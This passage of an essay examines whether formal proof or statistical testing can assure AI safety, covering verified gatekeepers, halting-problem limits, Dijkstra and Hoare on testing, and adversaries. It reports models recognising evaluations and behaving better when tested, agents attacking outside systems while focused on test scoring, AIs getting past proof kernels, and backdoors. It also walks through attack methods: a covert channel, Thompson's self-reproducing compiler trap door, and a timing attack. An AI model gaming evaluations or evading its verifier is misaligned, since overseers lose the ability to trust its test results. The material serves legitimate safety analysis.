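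### How far this is from a frontier model

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied related methods to a language model. It tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would keep predicting the same next token when its input changed slightly. With changes limited to one small radius, the method gave a positive answer for 40 per cent of 50 samples. The method depends on a safety margin, which the researchers raised from a factor of 1.5 to 2 because the smaller margin had produced false assurances. The larger margin produced none in their tests, but tests on samples do not prove that it never will.

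Companies rarely publish the sizes of their current frontier models, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. The properties to be proved are an even bigger obstacle than size. For image classifiers, the competition's proofs cover only small changes to particular images and don't apply to other images. Proofs about every state a system might be in appear only where the state consists of a few numbers, such as positions and speeds. A chatbot's input may be thousands of words long, and the network runs again for each token of the reply. A useful safety property would have to cover all such conversations, and someone would have to specify it before it could be proved.

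### Three ways round the problem

Developers might not need to prove anything about a large network if they change what the proof is about.

**A verified gatekeeper.** A network can propose actions while a small, verified program decides which ones to allow. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let g be the gap, v the speed and a the deceleration that the brakes can provide. The margin for stopping is

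M = g − v²/2a

Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so M stays constant. Ten times a second, the network outputs an acceleration, and the gatekeeper calculates what M would be a tenth of a second later. If M would be negative, the gatekeeper applies full braking instead. So if M starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, and the car never hits the obstacle. The gatekeeper supplies the intermediate assertion that the network lacks, and the proof does not involve the network.

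The gatekeeper's weak point is the information it depends on. The world model may be wrong about the brakes, and the car has to measure g. If it relies on a neural network to find pedestrians in a camera image, the proof again depends on an unverified network. The competition's sentence classifiers show the same difficulty with language. Their designers suggest using verified networks like these to screen what reaches a larger system. But the input to each classifier is a set of 30 numbers that another, unverified network produces from a sentence. The winner also found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 properties, though some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

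**Distillation into code.** Tegmark and Omohundro want neural networks to do the learning, and other tools to extract what they have learned as ordinary code that people can verify. If only the code runs, nobody needs to prove the network safe. The two-neuron network above distils perfectly because y is the absolute value of x, which makes the bound obvious.

But someone has to find the code, and there may be no short version. A network that recognises pedestrians may rely on thousands of small regularities, and a program that listed them all could be as hard to understand as the network. A shorter program that only approximates the network may work less well. In small cases, automated tools can at least check how closely the two match. One benchmark compares a set of simple linear formulas with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft and has only four inputs. Several tools settled all 60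 problems in the benchmark, and found that the network stayed within the stated distance of the formulas in 59 of them.

A network can also produce a proof with each answer, as Claude did for Fermat's Last Theorem. This works for a translator from C to Rust, where the C program serves as the specification, but nobody can state formally what it means for a photograph to show a pedestrian. Finding a proof may also take too long for use in a moving car.

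### The halting problem

All these approaches need a checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe. An old objection is that the halting problem makes this impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then, if M stops, does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops. A checker that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

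The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but one can still prove a particular program safe, as Hoare's rules allow for y := x + 1. The theorem also does not apply to a single pass through an ordinary network, which always stops after a fixed number of steps. In principle, a computer could test such a network on all 256³⁰⁷² possible small colour images. This would take far too long in practice, but that limit is separate from the theorem. The halting problem matters more for AI agents that write and run their own programs.

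In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that judges whether programs obey a rule. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, but every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check. He proves that the limits depend on the rule. If the rule is "never do X", running a program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can certify every program that complies. If the rule is "answer every request eventually", or that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, no method can certify every program that complies, and none can expose every program that doesn't.

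His paper also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper will not certify, provided the gatekeeper never certifies an unsafe program. The constructed program, q, searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one.

1. If a certificate for q existed, q would find it and do the forbidden thing. The gatekeeper would then have certified an unsafe program, which we assumed it never does.
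2. So there is no certificate, and q searches for ever.
3. q therefore never does anything forbidden. It is safe, but the gatekeeper cannot certify it.

The program q is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own checking program. A time limit makes the question decidable, but a similar argument shows that a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program. These results describe worst cases. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, and among those whose behaviour he could establish, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. This gives little assurance about programs written to get past the gatekeeper.

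### A second impossibility claim

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on certifying individual outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The theorem says that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

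x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

The argument is correct. If the system could prove such a statement, a short program could search all proofs until it found one and then print x. That program would need only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write, so K(x) would be less than n.

But this result concerns the second half of the statement, and Gregory Chaitin had proved in the 1970s that proof systems cannot establish high complexity. Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant outputs above a given complexity does not follow. If the policy is "the output begins with 0", half of all possible outputs comply, including extremely complex ones. A checker can certify each of them by reading one digit, without proving that the output is complex.

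Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of looking for one verifier that covers everything. This is sensible, but the theorem does not support it. The attached proofs also belong to some fixed system, so if the conclusion were right, it would limit them too.

### The price of rejecting whatever is unproved

Neither paper rules out a gatekeeper that accepts only what it can prove safe. The halting argument rules out a gatekeeper that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one, but a gatekeeper that is allowed to reject some safe programs can still avoid accepting any unsafe ones. Linux already uses such a checker, the eBPF verifier, for small programs that users add to its kernel.

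The drawback is that it rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many for a crude rule that accepts a program only if the forbidden instruction appears nowhere in it. Of all possible safe machines, the rule accepted 71.9 per cent of those with three internal states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. A better checker would reject fewer safe programs, but the argument about q shows that every checker rejects some.

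When the crude rule rejects a safe program, the author can sometimes rewrite the program without changing what it does. A safe program never reaches its forbidden instruction, so the author can replace that instruction with "stop", and the rule will accept the new version. An AI agent whose program is rejected could make this change itself. The change works because the forbidden act is a single instruction. A shortage of insulin can result from a series of ordinary orders, so there is no one instruction to replace.

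## Testing, proof and AI safety evaluations

If nobody can prove that the purchasing agent avoids shortages, the health service can still test it. Developers already judge large AI systems mainly by testing. They run evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks, and employ red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour. The case for guaranteed safe AI depends partly on the claim that such tests cannot give enough assurance, which programmers have argued about since 1969.

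### Dijkstra's multiplier

The best-known argument about the limits of testing concerns a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It was in a computer at the Dutch university where Edsger Dijkstra taught, and in *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could check that it worked correctly. Each number has 2²⁷ possible values, so there are 2⁵⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, trying every pair would take about 3.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 11,400 years. Dijkstra put the time at more than 10,000 years.

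He concluded that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His reasoning has four steps:

1. A test shows what a program does with one input.
2. If testers know nothing about the program's structure, its result for one input implies nothing about its result for another.
3. Testers have time for only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.
4. So a program can pass every test they have time for and still be wrong for some other input.

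Dijkstra proposed to stop treating the program as a black box and to reason from its structure. In a shorter paper, *Structured programming*, he inferred that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text. The four steps do not establish this, because they show only that tests alone are not enough. Fetzer later pointed out that the text does not determine what a machine will do.

The third step also has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew testers can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are few enough. This is now almost practical for his own multiplier. A modern processor checking a billion pairs a second would finish in about seven months, and a thousand of them would need five hours. A multiplier for 64-bit numbers still has far too many possible pairs to test.

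More importantly, the conclusion is limited to certainty. Tests that cannot prove a program correct may still show that it very rarely fails.

### What clean tests establish

Dijkstra noticed that the multiplier would perform almost none of the possible multiplications during its lifetime. Since nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to do, he demanded that all of them be right. But the same fact also supports statistical testing. If only a few multiplications will ever matter, the important number is the circuit's failure rate on the pairs people actually give it, which testers can estimate from a sample.

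Suppose a program fails on a proportion p of the inputs it meets in actual use, and testers draw n inputs independently from that use. As with the sample of opened chips, the probability that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If we set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, then for small p

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, at most about one in 20 batches of n trials would produce no failures. The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000 whether the program has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs or 2¹²⁸.

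Dalrymple and colleagues use this kind of reasoning themselves. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, they say, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that failed once in a million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the test shows only that the car fails less than three times per million miles.

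### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

To show that a failure rate is ten times lower, testers need ten times as many trials, which becomes impossible for the most critical systems. American rules for airliners call for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

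In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long a test of this kind would take. They considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would have to wait, on average, about 10¹⁰ hours, or roughly a million years, to see it fail once.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
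|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. They also asked whether engineers could keep removing bugs until the projected failure rate was low enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

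Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for t hours without failure, the observer can give it an even chance of running for another t hours. An even chance of a billion hours therefore requires a test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but not by much unless it is already very strong. In one of their examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins. They wrote that engineers might build software this reliable but would not know it until after a great deal of use.

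They thought a proof did not fill the gap, because if it contained a mistake, the program's true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce this problem, and machine checking has since done so. But they did not think such techniques would answer Smith's objection that even a sound proof is about a model of the world.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their message still held. Cheap computing now let testers simulate far more tests, so the doubt was now whether anyone could trust the simulator and the program that judged the results. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and its owners' budget. They also complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties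 turned out to be false.

Their retrospective makes a better case for proof than the 1993 paper did. They argued that good methods and proofs are evidence that a program has no faults at all, which is different from evidence about its failure rate. If engineers are 90 per cent sure that an aircraft's software is perfect, the chance that it ever fails in the fleet is at most one in ten, about the same as with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour over 30 years. No feasible amount of testing could justify claiming that rate, but a good proof might justify 90 per cent confidence in perfection. However, that confidence is not as safe as the failure rate, because imperfect software may fail often and every aircraft would have the same fault.

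### How guaranteed safe AI uses the argument

Dalrymple and colleagues make much the same argument about red-teaming as Dijkstra made about program testing. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor triggered by an input that testers never try, and use cryptography to make the backdoor very hard to detect without knowing that input.

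Dalrymple and colleagues see a use for statistics, as the example of the car shows. They accept that developers can get stronger bounds from adversarial tests, from simulations with randomly varied conditions, and from understanding how a system works inside. They also suggest combining safeguards that fail independently. As with two proof checkers, the gain depends on that independence. Butler and Finelli examined the assumption for separately written versions of a program and found that nobody could confirm it by experiment at the levels of reliability that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues' main objection is that every empirical bound needs strong assumptions, such as that the test inputs resemble those in actual use. They expect these assumptions to become inadequate as AI systems grow more capable, so they want a guarantee based on a world model.

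The 3/n rule still limits that guarantee, because checking the world model against records yields evidence no faster than testing does. The guarantee can exceed that limit only where people have other reasons to believe the model, such as well-tested physics.

### Where the statistical reply fails for AI

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials come from actual use. AI evaluators usually have to write their tests before anyone knows how people will use the system. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 is in a language that the evaluation leaves out, and the model gives harmful answers in every conversation in that language. It could pass 30,000 tests, which would seem to put the failure rate below one in 10,000, even though the true rate is at least one in 1,000.

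The way a program is used can also change after testing. Java's standard binary search contained an overflow bug for nearly a decade, according to Amrollahi and colleagues. It added two positions to find the middle of a list, and in 32-bit arithmetic that sum can overflow only if the list has more than about a billion items. While nobody searched lists that long, a sample of real searches would have correctly put the failure rate at zero. If people later searched longer lists, the rate could rise without any change to the program. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Prediction is harder still for an AI agent, because its own actions help to create its environment.

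Independence fails when tests resemble one another. If evaluators make 30,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic scenarios 300 times each, and the model treats every version of a scenario alike, they have in effect run only 100 trials. The bound is then 3 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. The correct bound will usually lie between these figures, but readers cannot tell where if evaluators report only the number of prompts.

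The system also has to stay the same for evidence of its reliability to accumulate. Developers often correct and retrain their models, and a correction can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident in a correction was to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. A developer who releases a new version every two months can gather at most two months of evidence from real use about each version.

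### Systems that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which Dijkstra's multiplier could not do. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues worried that a system might behave well only because it had noticed features of the test environment, and researchers have since begun to measure how often models notice such features.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* with OpenAI. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less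 common and that a lack of it made them more common, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

Earlier that year, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues had directly measured how well models recognise evaluations. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models may well have closed that gap.

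A small change to the 3/n rule shows what recognition does to the evidence. Let p be the failure rate in actual use, and suppose that a model recognises a test with probability r and always behaves well when it does. Its failure rate in tests is then (1 − r)p, so n clean tests show only that

p < 3 / (n(1 − r))

If r = 0.9, the bound is ten times weaker than it looks, and 30,000 clean tests give only the bound that 3,000 should. If r = 1, they provide no bound. Evaluators cannot reliably estimate r from the model's written reasoning, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The formula also assumes that the model recognises all tests equally well. Tests of the most serious misbehaviour are probably the easiest to recognise, because they must put the model in situations that rarely occur.

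Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real tasks. They can also monitor the system in use, where the inputs are real, although the first sign of a rare fault may again be the disaster it causes.

### What evaluations can do that proofs cannot

Despite these faults, an evaluation has advantages that a proof lacks. It runs the real network on real chips, so it can expose mistakes in the compiler, the arithmetic or the wiring that a proof about π would leave out. Fuzzing lean-zip, for example, exposed an overflow in Lean's runtime. An evaluation also doesn't need a complete definition of harm. A pharmacist who reads the agent's orders can see that one is dangerous without having specified danger in advance. However, someone still has to judge the results, and an automatic judge can be wrong.

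Tests also find many faults. Amrollahi and colleagues want benchmarks for AI-written code to require proofs, but their own experiment illustrates the value of tests. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write small programs in Lean for two sets of tasks, Verina and VeriBench. When a program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 attempts to prove that it violated its specification.

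| Model and tasks | Failed the tests | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 10 | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 8 | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 61 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 52 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The tests exposed 131 faulty programs, and the search for counterexamples found no others. Of the 382 programs that passed, the models could prove only 66 correct. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. They rightly argue that a user still has no machine-checked reason to rely on these programs, but the experiment is not evidence that passing the tests is a poor sign of correctness.

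The low number of proofs also reflects the models and the set-up as much as the programs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) let GPT-5.4 search Lean's mathematical library while it worked. With up to 50 calls per task, the model produced verified solutions for 95 per cent of 423 specifications from a different benchmark.

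### Holding test-passing code to proof

*SWE-Proof* (2026) ran a harder trial on real software. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 problems that programmers had reported in large software projects, each with a known correct repair. Its pipeline writes a formal specification for the new code in each repair and uses axioms to describe the existing functions that code calls. *SWE-Proof* then examined repairs written by Claude Opus 4.8. A quarter of those that passed the projects' tests had counterexamples, inputs for which the new code violated the specification.

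This is much stronger evidence for Dijkstra's point than the 66 proofs were, because it concerns the ordinary work that companies now give to AI and provides actual inputs instead of a failure to find a proof. But some counterexamples may not be bugs that a user would care about. The pipeline wrote the specifications, and a specification built around one correct repair might rule out another acceptable repair. The proofs also rely on the axioms about existing functions.

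The researchers found that giving Claude a structured specification in ordinary language did not remove the problem, while giving it a correct formal one raised the share of issues Claude resolved from 85 to 95 per cent. So a formal specification can improve a program while the AI is writing it, as well as expose its mistakes afterwards. However, someone has to have the correct specification first, and the pipeline here could start from a repair that people already knew was right, which nobody has for a new problem.

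Specifications also need testing. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) treats a verifier's acceptance of AI-written code as necessary but the weakest of several checks. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, an AI can get a program accepted without stating any postcondition, which is a requirement for the program's result. The paper proposes rejecting such programs automatically. It also describes a check from another project, VeriContest, that turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. If the postcondition allows a wrong output, the specification is incomplete. This check is a test on a finite number of examples, so it can find gaps in a specification but cannot prove that there are none.

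### Hoare's admission

Hoare (1996), the founder of the axiomatic method, told a conference on formal methods that software had become reliable largely without them. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, he wrote that the problem of program correctness had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted". He cited an analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only about ten, mostly through wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment. Telephone exchanges kept working even though they ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year.

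Hoare credited the same methods that other engineers use: careful design reviews, planned tests, steady correction of faults in products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Proof had played only a small direct part, though he thought the ideas behind it had shaped good practice.

He also answered Dijkstra. He wrote that tests in a well-run factory mainly check the process that made the product, rather than the product itself. If a program passes a severe set of tests at the first attempt, that is evidence that its programmers work well, and therefore that the untested parts are good too. If it fails, the programmers should find out what was wrong with their methods, not just fix the fault.

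This is a gap in Dijkstra's argument, because people who know how a program was developed are not treating it as a black box. But Littlewood and Strigini had already calculated how much confidence a good record justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about a method, and sees it succeed in all of n projects, should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that probability is 0.9, which is useful, but the remaining 0.1 chance of failure is far above 10⁻⁹. AI developers have few comparable projects to count, since each new model differs from the last in size, data and training.

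Hoare's answer also depends on what developers do with a failed test. If they train the model on the prompts it failed, it may learn to pass those tests and little else. Hoare recommended choosing tests at random at the last minute, so that programmers under pressure could not adapt a program to them. Private tests can serve the same purpose in AI evaluations, as long as the model doesn't recognise them.

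He admitted that many programmers just correct each bug and move on, and that this works surprisingly well. He compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. People can swat the first kind and live comfortably with a larger swarm of the second. Littlewood and Strigini report similar data from some large systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Users can tolerate such faults as long as only chance triggers them.

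## Accidental faults and adversarial search

A fault that users would meet by chance once in 5,000 years can do harm within an hour if someone is looking for it. This may be a reason to set the old dispute aside. One could say that its participants argued about programmers' mistakes, which do harm only when someone stumbles on them, while AI safety has to deal with faults that an attacker or a capable AI system searches for. *Assurance*, a National Academies chapter on software, similarly distinguishes correct behaviour under expected conditions from secure behaviour under malicious attack, and calls security a more recent concern.

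The difference between accidental faults and adversarial search matters a great deal for testing, but an adversary can defeat a proof as well as a test. Researchers in program verification were thinking about adversaries long before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI.

### One bad input in a billion

Suppose a program fails on one in every 10⁹ of its possible inputs and receives a million random inputs a day. The expected number of failures per day is

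10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³

or one in about a thousand days. Testers who ran the program at the same rate for three months would have a 91 per cent chance of missing the fault.

Suppose the inputs are nine-digit codes and the program fails on exactly one of them. An attacker who can try a million codes a day may find that code far sooner than random testing at the same rate would, depending on what the program reveals.

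| What the attacker can learn | Tries needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether a code worked | 500 million on average | 500 days |
| How many leading digits are right | At most 90 | 8 seconds |
| The program's source code | 1 | None to speak of |

The middle row describes a program that compares the digits one at a time and takes slightly longer after each match. The attacker times the replies and so needs at most ten tries for each digit.

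The 3/n rule for clean tests estimates the failure rate on inputs that users send, so it does not apply to the inputs an attacker chooses. In the exchange over Dickson's critique, Omohundro said that an adversary does not care about such bounds and looks for odd cases, such as inputs long enough to overflow a program's memory. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker may be better than the red team at finding dangerous inputs.

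### Hostile users in the 1970s

Computer security became a serious worry in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the first clear statement of the problem to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computer conference that military systems had to treat users' programs as hostile. In 1972 a US Air Force panel reported that every team that had tried to break into an existing system had succeeded.

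Roger Schell, the major who commissioned that panel, thought it was futile to repair each hole as it appeared. A system might survive an attack only because the attackers lacked imagination. He wanted a small part of the operating system, called the security kernel (different from a proof assistant's kernel), to allow or refuse every request for access, and he wanted a proof that this kernel followed a mathematical model of security.

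Government agencies responsible for secure computing then funded much of the early research. They supported the verification group at SRI International in California throughout the 1970s, and security money often paid for the period's other automated verification systems. In 1979, the year De Millo and colleagues published their criticism of program proofs, Schell told an Air Force audience that his kind of kernel was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of. Parnas also had an opponent in mind when he warned about Soviet countermeasures.

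Military planners in the 1970s prepared for hostile users and programmers, but they did not expect the verified system itself to search for ways around its specification, as an AI system now might.

### When the adversary supplies the inputs

A proof is most useful against an outside attacker who can only send inputs, because skill at finding rare inputs then doesn't help the attacker.

The best-known trial of this idea involved Little Bird, a drone that the American defence research agency DARPA equipped with formally verified software. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, professional hackers had six weeks with the drone and more access to its network than a real attacker could expect, but could not disrupt its operation. CSIAC also cites the DARPA programme as a demonstration that formal methods can secure military systems. Schell's warning about unimaginative teams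 applies here too. Still, serious attempts on unverified systems in his day seem always to have succeeded, so the hackers' failure with this much time and access is good evidence for verification.

Outsiders can also attack whatever the model leaves out. The most influential security model of the 1970s, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, had two main rules. A program could not read a file classified above its user's clearance, and a program that had read secret material could not write to a less secret file. The ban on writing was there to stop Trojan horses, programs that do their visible job while secretly copying data. But as MacKenzie and Pottinger explain, a Trojan horse could obey both rules and still leak secrets:

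1. The Trojan horse has read a top-secret file. Under the rules, it may also read an unclassified file, though it may not change it.
2. To prevent confusion, the computer refuses to let anyone change a file while someone else is reading it.
3. An accomplice without clearance keeps trying to change the unclassified file. The Trojan horse reads the file to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0.
4. The accomplice records a 1 for every refusal and a 0 for every success.

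Specialists call this a covert channel. Designers found they could not remove every such channel from a shared computer, and one influential project settled for reducing them to "acceptable bandwidths". The acceptable rate depends on the secret. At one bit a second, a page of 3,000 characters takes nearly seven hours to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key takes about two minutes.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer later proposed a stronger requirement, that nothing one group of users does may affect what another group sees. With this requirement, the specification covers covert channels. Critics complained that it worsened the conflict between security and useful functions, much as a very conservative world model makes a verifier block useful actions.

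### When the adversary writes the program or the proof

An adversary who writes the code can plant a fault instead of looking for one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how to do this without leaving a trace in any program's source code. He used the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.
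2. He added another change, which took effect when the compiler compiled its own source code and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this altered version and installed it as the official compiler.
4. The changes could then be deleted from the source code, because the installed compiler would put them back every time.

Someone who read the source code of both programs, or proved it correct, would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level verification protects people who use untrusted code. He added that similar tricks at lower levels, such as in a processor's built-in instructions, would be even harder to detect. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a hardware attack in which a rare instruction slowly charges a hidden capacitor until the attacker gains access.

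Thompson said he had first read of the idea in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a study of the Multics operating system. It described a trap door, or hidden entrance, in a compiler that could survive "even a complete recompilation of the entire system". Karger and Schell had also planted trap doors of their own. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) recall that one opened only with a key, so that neither accident nor testing would reveal it. They put a harmless one into the development system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, shipped it to the Pentagon. The 1974 study hinted at this trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later.

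A proof can rule out a trap door that testing cannot. If the trap door opens with a 64-bit key, a tester trying a million keys a day would need about 50 billion years to try them all. A proof that no input opens a session without the right password covers every input, including that key.

However, the proof has to be about the code that runs. The American security criteria of 1985, known as the Orange Book, did not require this even for the highest rating. Developers had to show that a system's specification agreed with a model of security, but not that the program agreed with the specification. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built the theorem prover that SRI used, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". A hostile programmer could have added a trap door to the program without affecting the proof. The Orange Book did require developers seeking the top rating to build new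 versions with a closely controlled compiler, a precaution that Karger and Schell trace to their warning about compilers.

A hostile programmer can also exploit gaps in a specification. An honest programmer who writes a sorting program is very unlikely to make it send the customer list to a stranger, but a hostile one may do so because the specification does not forbid it. In 1985 John McLean described a system that answered every request by lowering all its files and users to the lowest security level, and claimed that Bell and LaPadula's main security theorem held for it. Specialists disagree about whether this refutes their model, but the system clearly fails to protect secrets.

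Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". Thompson's lecture shows that the AI must not write the compiler that builds the checker either. A corrupt compiler could make a proof kernel accept any proof containing a certain pattern, and people reading the kernel's source code would see nothing unusual. AI systems have already found ways past proof kernels even when nobody had tampered with the kernels. A regulator could build the kernel with several unrelated compilers, run it on different makes of processor and compare the results, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

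### When the verified system chooses the plan

The agent that buys medicines can cause the same kind of trouble without being hostile. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans for next month's orders. Its world model assigns each plan its true value plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so they average zero and about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1.

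The plan with the highest modelled value is then the one with the largest error. Each error has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding 3.09 standard deviations, so on average one plan in 1,000 will have an error that large. The largest error among 1,000 plans is slightly greater on average, at 3.24. The agent therefore overrates the plan it picks by about 3.2 standard deviations, even though its model is unbiased.

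| Plans compared | Average overrating of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A more capable agent that compares more plans will overrate its chosen plan by more, even if its model is no worse. The search can still find better plans. If the plans' true values are independent of the errors and vary as widely, the highest-rated of 1,000 plans is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan and overrated by the same amount.

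For safety, what matters most is whether the model leaves out a kind of harm that also makes a plan look attractive. Suppose one plan in 1,000 relies on a supplier of fake drugs, and the model has no place for fakes. If the agent chose a plan at random, there would be a 0.1 per cent chance that it chose a fraudulent one. But fake drugs are cheap, so any plan that uses them looks best. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 plans does so is

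1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The agent's ordinary preference for low prices has raised the risk from 0.1 per cent to 63 per cent. A verifier that uses the same world model will approve the plan.

The bound ε + Tδ covers this risk only if δ holds for the orders the agent selects. An estimate of δ from a sample of typical orders would probably miss the fraud.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, partly to relieve this pressure to optimise. If the agent in the example with equally good plans chose at random from the better-looking half instead of taking the best-looking one, the average overrating would fall from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.8. In the example with fake drugs, the same choice would reduce the chance of picking a fraudulent plan to about 0.2 per cent, but the health service would pay higher prices.

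A system that understood how its verifier worked could also deliberately look for the gaps. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents that had attacked outside systems during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored.

### Whether only proof can withstand an adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the threat of adversaries makes proof necessary. They cite a theoretical result that if training weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it, adversarial prompts can still elicit it. Training that makes a failure a million times rarer greatly reduces the risk of accidental failure, but may only slightly delay an attacker who can search for it efficiently. They therefore want systems with no such failures, and they regard proof as the only trustworthy evidence that there are none.

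Cryptography is a counterexample to the general claim. Every encrypted message has an input that defeats the encryption, namely the right key, and everybody knows it exists. People still rely on encryption because they believe no attacker can find the key much faster than by guessing. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that communications security specialists traditionally aimed for a very low probability of failure, while computer security specialists wanted certainty. A known weakness can be tolerable if the system gives an attacker no hints about how to exploit it. But most software reveals far more to an attacker than a good cipher does, so Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is stronger for ordinary programs.

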